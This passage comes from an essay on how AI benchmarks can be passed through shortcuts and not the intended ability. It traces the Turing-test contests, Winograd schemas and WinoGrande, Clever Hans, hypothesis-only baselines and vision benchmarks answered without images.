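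The shallow methods proved useful. At the sixth Message Understanding Conference, in 1995, the best system for finding names of people, organisations and places had 96% recall and 97% precision, although all the test articles came from the Wall Street Journal. Companies sold a couple of the name-finding systems, and government agencies were adopting several. SRI adapted FASTUS for commercial clients and for military messages. Pattern matching is a good way to extract information for someone who wants a database of attacks or company mergers. It is a shortcut only if the score is supposed to measure understanding, as the conference's name implied.

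The methods also had a limit. By 1995 most entrants used a series of pattern-matching stages like those in FASTUS, and the best system at filling in complete event records reached only 47% recall and 70% precision. On a different extraction task, about joint ventures, the best human analyst had reached 82% recall and 84% precision. Grishman and Sundheim suspected that many systems had solved the same easy problems and were stuck on the same hard ones. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledged that FASTUS had bypassed many linguistic problems that researchers would eventually have to face.

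### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Competition can separate scores from ability in several ways, not all of which involve tricks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four in their paper on variants of Goodhart's law.

The regressional kind arises because any score depends partly on chance as well as ability, so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. If twenty systems each have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test of 100 questions, the leader will score about 87% on average, and will probably score lower on the next test.

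In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds over the usual range of scores breaks down outside it. Schoolchildren who do arithmetic quickly and accurately tend to understand mathematics better. A pocket calculator is faster and more accurate than any of them, but it doesn't understand mathematics.

The causal kind occurs when people raise a score by changing something that accompanies the ability but doesn't produce it. For example, Weintraub's program imitated human typing, which made it more convincing without improving its conversation.

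The adversarial kind requires somebody who knows how the test works and whose aims differ from those of its makers. Hutchens was such a person when he prepared jokes to answer the judges' usual trick questions.

Luck and tricks need different remedies. A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but an entrant with a joke ready for every sum will do as well on a hundred sums as on one.

### A machine with every answer stored

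The philosopher Ned Block, a referee at the 1991 contest, had already described a machine that would use a trick to pass even a test with unrestricted conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981), he imagines programmers who list every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

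This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge said, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that no number of sensible replies is enough for intelligence, since how a system produces them also matters. Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent.

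The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. By Block's own rough estimate, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

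Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes the logical point and asks what a real machine could do. The first of his two arguments is about sampling. A few good conversations show only that the machine could handle those few, but if the tests are a random sample of everything a judge might say, they are evidence about the rest too. A machine able to handle less than half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of responding sensibly in at least 75 of 100 such tests. With 1,000 tests and the same 75% pass mark, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that passes by relying on memory must therefore have stored answers for a large share of all possible conversations.

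The other part is about storage:

- The smallest region that could hold one bit of information is a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, so a cubic metre holds at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
- The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of at most about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. That allows 10¹⁸⁴ bits in all, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.
- English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of possible conversations. For *n* characters there are about 2ⁿ.
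- 2ⁿ passes 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670, or roughly 140 words.

At normal speaking speed, 140 words take less than a minute, so a machine the size of the universe would run out of storage in under a minute of conversation. This result hardly depends on the universe's exact storage capacity. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough to exceed it.

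The calculation rules out a machine that works purely by looking up whole conversations. Shieber acknowledges that it doesn't show that whatever passes must be intelligent, and claims only to have answered Block's argument. A program could save space by using one stored reply in many conversations, as ELIZA did. Block suggested combining a modest store of conversations with Weizenbaum's tricks, and pointed out that the program would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things.

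The sampling argument also depends on judges being unpredictable, but the judges in Hutchens's transcripts were predictable. If their questions came from a stock of 1,000, and each could be answered without regard to the earlier conversation, a program would need only 1,000 stored replies to answer them all. Restricting the topic or the time makes this easier because the stored replies have less variety to cover.

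Shieber also describes a six-line program that needs almost no memory. It talks to two judges at once and relays each one's messages to the other. Each judge is therefore talking to an intelligent person, and the program passes both tests. The trick depends on an oversight by whoever set up the connections, not on a restriction on topics.

### Has the gap closed?

Shieber's second premise no longer holds. Language models can now converse at length on almost any subject, so organisers don't have to restrict the topic to give them a chance. Tricks have also lost most of their advantage on the 1991 tests, because a program that can discuss wine has little need to evade questions with whimsy. Those contests now correspond to the period after the twelfth year in the numerical example.

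A test that every system passes cannot rank them, so researchers move to harder ones. The MUC organisers did this on a small scale when they saw little point in repeating the name-finding task under the same rules. On a new test that systems mostly fail, a trick can again raise scores more than a year of research. The range between too hard and too easy to game has therefore moved to harder tasks, and its width depends on the test.

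The Loebner committee restricted its contest to make it easier for the programs, but benchmark makers now restrict their tests largely so that they can mark thousands of answers cheaply and consistently. The fixed questions and automatic marking that make this possible also leave openings for shortcuts, however capable the systems become. Greater ability may help a system find those openings.

Shieber proposed replacing behavioural contests with a prize modelled on the Nobels, which a committee would award for important discoveries, and only in years when one deserved it. This would free researchers from a yearly deadline, but it wouldn't help people who need to choose between two systems now, which is a large part of what benchmarks are for.

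The word "any" in his conclusion is also too strong. The fourth premise is a generalisation from experience, and Kremer's prize shows that a narrow task can resist tricks. An aircraft that completes the course under human power has flown, however it was built, whereas a plausible reply is only a sign of understanding. Name finding is more like the flight, because a system that reliably finds names in news articles has the ability its users want. The dilemma is most serious when a test's makers treat success on a narrow task as evidence of a much broader ability.

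## Could better questions close the loopholes?

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought that a different kind of question could succeed where new contest rules had failed. In a 2013 prize lecture, published as *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014), he asked what researchers learn when "a good semblance of a behaviour can be achieved using cheap tricks". He rejected both the view that intelligence is itself a bag of tricks and the view, close to Ned Block's, that good behaviour can never be enough. He wanted to judge systems by their behaviour, but also to have researchers study what that behaviour depends on and how a system can achieve it. Testing systems this way requires questions that nobody can answer well without the relevant knowledge. Levesque had proposed a test of this kind in 2010.

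### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, complained that Loebner transcripts contained jokes, puns and emotional outbursts, but hardly any direct answers. They proposed short questions about pronouns instead. In their best-known example, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

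A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis included a pair about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Each schema mentions two parties and has a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. Changing one special word changes which party the pronoun refers to. The organisers choose one sentence from each pair at random, and the system never sees the other.

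The pairing defeats any rule that ignores the special word, because such a rule must give both versions the same answer and so gets one of them wrong. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to "it" answers "suitcase" both times. It would score exactly 50% on a test that contained both halves of every pair, and can expect 50% on a random selection of halves. Choosing the first noun, or the longer one, works no better.

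A program might still use the special word to find the answer without understanding the sentence. Levesque and his co-authors gave the example of women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck removes the clue. They wanted every schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably give the answer.

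They expected a successful system to need common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that writers rarely bother to state. But they did not insist on any particular method. They wrote "so be it" if statistics from text worked better than explicit knowledge and reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they said that a system using statistics alone would violate the spirit of the test. They never settled which view would apply if such a system won.

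### What the critics expected

Some researchers doubted the plan from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Ernest Davis on 5 February 2011. Hofstadter liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of problem among thousands. He predicted that a challenge would attract clever engineers, who would develop "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type without advancing language understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the schemas, given the right resources.

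Davis considered the danger himself in a 2015 note, *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The worst outcome, he thought, would be a program that could handle halves of Winograd schemas and nothing else. It might guess what the missing half was, or exploit the habits of the few people who wrote the schemas. There might even be so few possible schemas that somebody could program an answer to each type. He thought all of this unlikely, but suggested a safeguard: make half the test out of difficult pronouns from ordinary text. A trick that solved every schema but had to guess on the ordinary sentences would score

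0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%,

so he proposed a pass mark of about 85%.

Others wanted systems to explain their answers. Davis disagreed, because judges would have to assess the explanations and scoring would no longer be simple. He also doubted that people could pass. In one schema, a sack of potatoes lies above a bag of flour, "so it had to be moved first". Most people asked how they knew that "it" was the potatoes would say that the potatoes were on top. Davis suspected that a program could fake an explanation like that more easily than it could find the answer.

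He also said that if statistical techniques were enough to work out what pronouns refer to, he would be ready to believe they were enough for intelligence in general. He did not expect anyone to test this soon.

### From guesswork to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The qualifying round, held before the schemas, consisted of 60 pronoun questions drawn from existing texts. Six systems attempted it, and the best scored 58%. Most of the questions had two possible answers. If all six systems had guessed at random between two answers each time, there would have been a slightly better than even chance of at least one scoring 58% or more. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most entrants had given their systems only the knowledge that the published examples required, which did not help with new ones.

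Language models then changed the picture quickly. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It can attempt a schema without any special machinery: a researcher replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and takes whichever sentence the model rates as more probable. Accuracy on the standard collection of 273 schema sentences rose as follows:

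| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Early language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model from Google, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with extra training on similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

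People scored 92.1% on the schemas in one study and 96.5% in another. Vid Kocijan, who led the work that produced the 72.5% result, was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted.

Kocijan later joined Davis, Morgenstern and two other researchers in writing a retrospective on the challenge. They concluded that Hofstadter and the other critics had been right, and that success on the schemas did not demonstrate commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

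### What had gone wrong

A 2018 study by Paul Trichelair and others found that 37 of the 273 sentences still contained forbidden clues and could be solved through simple associations. In one example, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so the special word is enough to identify the answer in both versions, and pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this.

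These 37 sentences can't explain the high scores, though. A system that solved all of them by association and guessed the other 236 would score about 57% on average. RoBERTa got 246 right. Even if it solved all 37 by association, it still answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%. If it was using tricks, people had not spotted most of them.

Such tricks were hard to rule out because nobody could properly check the design rules. To say whether a sentence is Google-proof, you have to specify which texts to search and what kind of statistic to look for. The authors had sometimes compared numbers of Google results, which change over time and ignore context. They also wanted readers not to notice that the pronoun was ambiguous, but as far as they knew, nobody had tested this. Even the line between word association and common sense was unclear, since knowing that people repair roofs is knowledge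 about the world.

Good schemas were also scarce. Davis wrote most of them himself, at a steady three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. For example, he considered a sentence saying that Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of "them" were quite foolish or, in the other version, worthless. "Them" would mean the mistakes in the first version and the books in the second. But "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that it would have given away the answer, and he couldn't find a way to fix this.

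Critics complained that 273 questions were too few, because the best of ten random guessers would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues replied that even 100 questions are plenty to distinguish a system that guesses from a person who scores about 95%. They worried more about coverage, since a few hundred sentences could touch only a small part of common sense. For instance, only one schema involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs.

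The designers also came to think they had been wrong to assume that a machine would need the same method as a person. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, so the designers took a correct answer as a sign of common sense. They had good arguments for this, but they had not proved that other methods would fail.

### Filtering out the clues

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), a much larger collection from the Allen Institute for AI, was based on the idea that a machine might detect clues that people miss in their own questions. The researchers paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, each including a word from a randomly chosen how-to article to vary the subjects. Other workers checked the results and discarded about a third. This left 53,000 questions, each with a blank in place of the pronoun and two options for filling it.

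The researchers then applied a filtering algorithm called AfLite:

1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then set aside, and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers to predict the correct option from the embeddings alone. Each learned from a different random set of 10,000 questions and was tested on the rest.
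3. They gave every question a score, the share of these test predictions that were right.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal or no more than 10,000 remained.

The reasoning is that if a very simple classifier can usually predict an answer from patterns in other questions, the question probably contains a clue that is common in the dataset. One rejected pair of questions was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The positive word goes with the thing the monkey loved, and the negative word with the thing he ignored. Many of the workers' questions followed this pattern, which no single word would reveal. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence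 to measure how easily the embeddings separated the two answers. Filtering by individual words lowered it only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AfLite lowered it to 0.12.

AfLite kept 12,282 questions. The best model, again RoBERTa, scored 79.1% on the test portion, while people scored 94.0%. With only the words near the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, so the local clues that had worried the designers were no longer enough to answer the questions.

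The 79.1% is hard to interpret. To reach it, RoBERTa trained on almost 41,000 questions, most of which the AfLite filter had rejected. With a random quarter of them, about 10,000, it still scored 74.7%. But when it trained on 9,248 questions that had survived the filter, it did no better than chance. These two sets were about the same size, so the rejected questions made the difference. RoBERTa learned something from them that also worked on the filtered test. Perhaps it learned traces of the patterns that AfLite was meant to remove, or perhaps the rejected questions were easier examples to learn the task from. AfLite doesn't separate these two cases, because it removes questions that are easy to predict, whatever makes them easy.

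The filter also damaged the original design by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. For those questions, nothing guarantees that choosing the nearest noun will fail half the time. Kocijan and colleagues also found sentences that broke the old rules. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something "were square", and the choices are the tables and the tablecloths. The filter kept the test difficult for about two years, but by 2021 a system had scored about 91% on WinoGrande.

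### Asking the same thing in other words

A system that understands a question should usually still answer it correctly after it is reworded. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions, which developers often use for reporting results because the answers to the test questions are private. The researchers discarded 82 questions as faulty and reworded the rest so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because of the excessive size of the _". They used language models to generate possible rewordings, then selected the best and often corrected them by hand.

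Every model did worse on the new versions. These are some of the results, with 50% being chance:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 74% | 68% |
| OPT (66 billion) | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 69% | 58% |

The drop was larger on a sample of 100 of the original Winograd sentences, where the biggest Llama 2 model fell from 88% to 66%. Many of those sentences had been on the web for years, so memorization may have raised the score on the original wording. Memorization does not seem to explain the WinoGrande results, because the largest model in another family, Pythia, fell from 63% to 52% even though its training data contained none of the validation questions.

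Gevers and colleagues concluded that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning, but their evidence is weakened because they changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they filled the blank with each option in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. The reworded questions have no words after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Those depend partly on how common each option is, so a model might give "suitcase" a higher probability than "trophy" for that reason alone. The researchers considered the new scoring a better measure of whether a model understands the reference, but acknowledged that it could account for the drop. Some of the new sentences may also have been poor. Three people checked a sample of 100, and only 85 were accepted by all three.

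Two members of the same team, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), later examined whether repaired tests are more useful in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They gave 23 openly available models four commonsense tests, including WinoGrande, and a revised version of each. They then checked how well the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. Three of the revisions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the order more, but the revised tests as a group predicted performance on the other tasks no better than the originals did. Some of the eight tasks were small (one had 31 questions), so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

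### Had the systems found a trick?

There is a good case that models used shortcuts to solve Winograd schemas. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and others changed the task's form, training and scoring to remove suspected shortcuts, and the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly. At least up to 2022, models that chose the right answer often failed to recognise the right explanation for it. RoBERTa came close to human accuracy on the schema test, which Levesque had proposed as an alternative to Turing's, but it could only fill in missing words and could not hold a conversation.

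There is also a reasonable case that these scores reflect real ability. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without any training on schemas, so it can't have learned a trick from practising them. Training on WinoGrande also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 86.4% to 90.6% on a rather different test, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the two tests might share the same hidden clues, but one would also expect this gain if the model had learned something about how events are connected. Anyone who calls every such regularity a trick would have to explain what genuine knowledge learned from text would look like.

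A third possibility is that the models had a real ability, but a narrower one than the designers supposed. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, made a comparison close to the one Davis had wanted in 2015. Language models did well on Winograd schemas but worse than specialised systems for working out references on some pronouns from ordinary text. Davis had assumed that a program able to solve schemas would be extremely good at difficult pronouns in general. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since Porada also found that datasets differ in what they count as a reference to the same thing. Even so, a narrower ability fits the evidence better than either extreme, because the models were far too accurate to be guessing or relying only on the known clues, but their accuracy carried over to new settings less well than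 a person's would.

Kocijan and colleagues judged the schemas an inadequate test of common sense, and nothing since has contradicted them. They also wrote that language models often gave nonsensical or plainly wrong answers, but that described the systems of 2022 and has dated much faster than their judgment of the schemas. Davis's remark about statistical techniques looks better now than it did then, because the approach that solved the schemas also led to systems that can do much more.

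In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected wrong answers and ambiguous wording in questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. Errors in the original answer keys had made these failures hard to see, because an answer marked wrong might have been right.

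## How can testers tell that a system is using shortcuts?

To find out how a system reached its answers, testers hide or change one part of the test and see whether the answers change as they would if the system had the intended ability. Investigators used most of the basic methods to study a horse more than a century ago.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, spell, read and know the calendar. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's success.

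Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. When the questioner could see a card with a number on it, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests. When only the horse could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each test knowing the answer.

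Hans was evidently getting help, and Pfungst used blinders to find out how. The first pair was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans had not. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, and several observers concluded that he didn't need to. Larger blinders showed that he did. Hans was right in 6% of 35 tests when he couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

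The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests had similar results. They are stronger evidence than the tests with blinders, because they show that the cue controlled Hans's answer even when that answer was wrong.

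### Why training picks up cues

Von Osten gave Hans bread and carrots for correct answers, and unintentionally taught him to get them by watching people's heads. Machine learning has the same weakness. A training program shows a network labelled examples and adjusts it to reduce its errors, and nothing in this process distinguishes cheating from solving the problem, as Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*. Geirhos and colleagues call the result shortcut learning, where training favours any feature that predicts the label on the data at hand, whether or not it would work elsewhere.

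Suppose a network is learning to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "nobody" appears in 1,000 of the training examples, and 950 of these are contradictions. A small adjustment that links "nobody" to "contradiction" makes the network right on 95% of them. Comparing the meanings of the two sentences would work better, but learning to do that requires many coordinated adjustments, and the first few may bring no improvement. Once the network has learned the cue, most of these examples produce little error, so they do little to teach it to compare meanings.

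People who check the questions can easily miss such a cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, explain that people examine examples one at a time, while the pattern is visible only across the whole dataset. A sentence that contains "nobody" is fine on its own, and a checker would have to compare many such sentences to see that most of them have the same label.

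### Hiding half of the question

A partial-input baseline is a system that sees only part of each question. If it does well, the missing part wasn't needed.

Researchers used this method heavily on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The best-known dataset, SNLI, contains 570,000 pairs. To create them, online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

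In natural language inference, a system must judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

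The workers' habits for writing quickly had left clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, a worker made it vaguer ("at least three people"). For the neutral sentence, the worker invented a purpose (helping to provide for her family), and for the contradiction, added "not". Across the dataset, "nobody", "never", "sleeping" and "cat" were signs of contradiction. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" was probably a sign because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have made things worse, because their example of an entailment turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment. Even the words most strongly linked to a label were fairly rare, so the classifier's success came from many small clues.

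Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the method on ten datasets. On six of them, their model, which saw only the hypothesis from each pair of sentences, clearly beat always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which used both sentences, had reached 80.6%.

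Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on pairs that language models wrote. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models share some writing patterns.

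To see whether ordinary systems took the shortcuts that the SNLI test allowed, Gururangan and colleagues divided its questions into "easy" ones, which their classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems relied heavily on artifacts. The gap supports that conclusion, but the best system must also have used something else, because a system that followed exactly the same cues as the classifier would have got every hard question wrong.

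### Options without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can hide the question and show only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column below estimates how often the model identified the answer without guessing, assuming it guessed at random the rest of the time.

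| Benchmark | Score expected from guessing | Score from options alone | Detected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

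Two of these tests were attempts to fix earlier versions. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after outside researchers showed that the right answer was often the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older test, HellaSwag, and was selected to reduce such problems. Models that were simply asked to choose an answer without seeing the text did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, Chandak and colleagues' model did better on GoldenSwag (93% against 87%). MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder, but a language model wrote many of the additional wrong answers, and these may be easier to recognise as wrong.

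The trained model shows how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use that information. Without the training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can see the question might not use the shortcut. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, who worked on the study, argues that unused shortcuts still matter because developers will eventually find them.

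Models also do well without special training when they see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. But a question isn't always bad because a model can answer it this way. If one option says that spiders eat grass, anyone who knows about spiders can reject it without reading the question, and such knowledge is part of what a science test should measure.

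*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, shows why testers should distinguish between answering without the question and using a shortcut. Models were much more accurate on questions that they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions that the toolkit classed as containing shortcuts. A tester who treated every success without the question as a shortcut would misjudge how shortcuts affect scores.

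### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Models can answer many questions in image benchmarks without seeing the image, although the makers of these benchmarks assume that they have to look at it. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of college subjects. It attributes this to some questions having wording that leaves only one plausible answer and others asking for a fact that the model already knows.

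Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate a model's general knowledge from what it learns from patterns in a particular test. They first scored a language model on the text of the questions, before training it on any of them. They then trained it on four fifths of the test and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored it on every question. The improvement in its score measures how much the test's own patterns reveal the answers.

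| Benchmark | Text only, before training | Text only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (sizes and positions of things in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The patterns in the first two tests were crude. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was 2. When CV-Bench asked which of two objects was closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they were an option, and a bookcase was right in none of 42. MMMU had few such patterns, but the larger model GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by using what it already knew.

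The patterns can mislead anyone who measures progress. Brown and colleagues took a model that can watch video and trained it on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model had become much better at judging space.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six image and video benchmarks, but left out the pictures without saying so. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy.

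The share of accuracy a model keeps without the images exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans would keep 71% of its accuracy without them by guessing, which gets about 50% right. MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, has five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 43.8% without them. Subtracting the 20 points expected from guessing leaves 41.5 and 23.8, so it kept about 57% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

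The same team trained a small text-only model on roughly 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model they tried, and it outscored the average radiologist by more than 10%. But its training let it learn patterns specific to the benchmark, so the result shows that a model can score well without seeing the X-rays, not that the other models ignored them.

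The results also depend on whether testers tell the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they said nothing. Many testers mention the missing image, so they may underestimate how much a model can do without it.

Results are harder to interpret when testers remove only part of an image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that deleting three quarters of the pieces into which a model divides an image lowered performance on POPE by only about 3%. POPE asks whether a particular object is in a photo. A quarter of a photo may be enough to tell whether it contains a dog, so the small drop may not show, as the paper suggests, that the test hardly requires vision.

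Some newer benchmarks pass the check of removing the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tests every question in its Polish benchmark once without the image and once without the text.

Models answer some questions correctly without the image by luck, so removing every such question can discard sound ones. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was 77% of them. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions. Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the filtering kept only questions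 that the model had already got wrong from the text, and a model that relies on the text will tend to repeat its mistakes. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the reduced tests only to compare the models used in the filtering.

### What a partial-input baseline can miss

When a baseline fails, the dataset may still be full of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues proved this by building one. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and made each pair of code words stand for a label:

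| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so the label can't be predicted from either half of the question alone. A system that sees both halves can answer every question correctly by memorising the nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence.

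They also found a natural example in SNLI. Their classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added only the last noun of the premise, so one word was enough to solve 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It learned, for instance, to predict a contradiction when that noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was about a boy crying, because people in photo captions usually smile at cameras. The word "camera" alone is not sensible evidence for that answer, but a hypothesis-only baseline could not have found the pattern.

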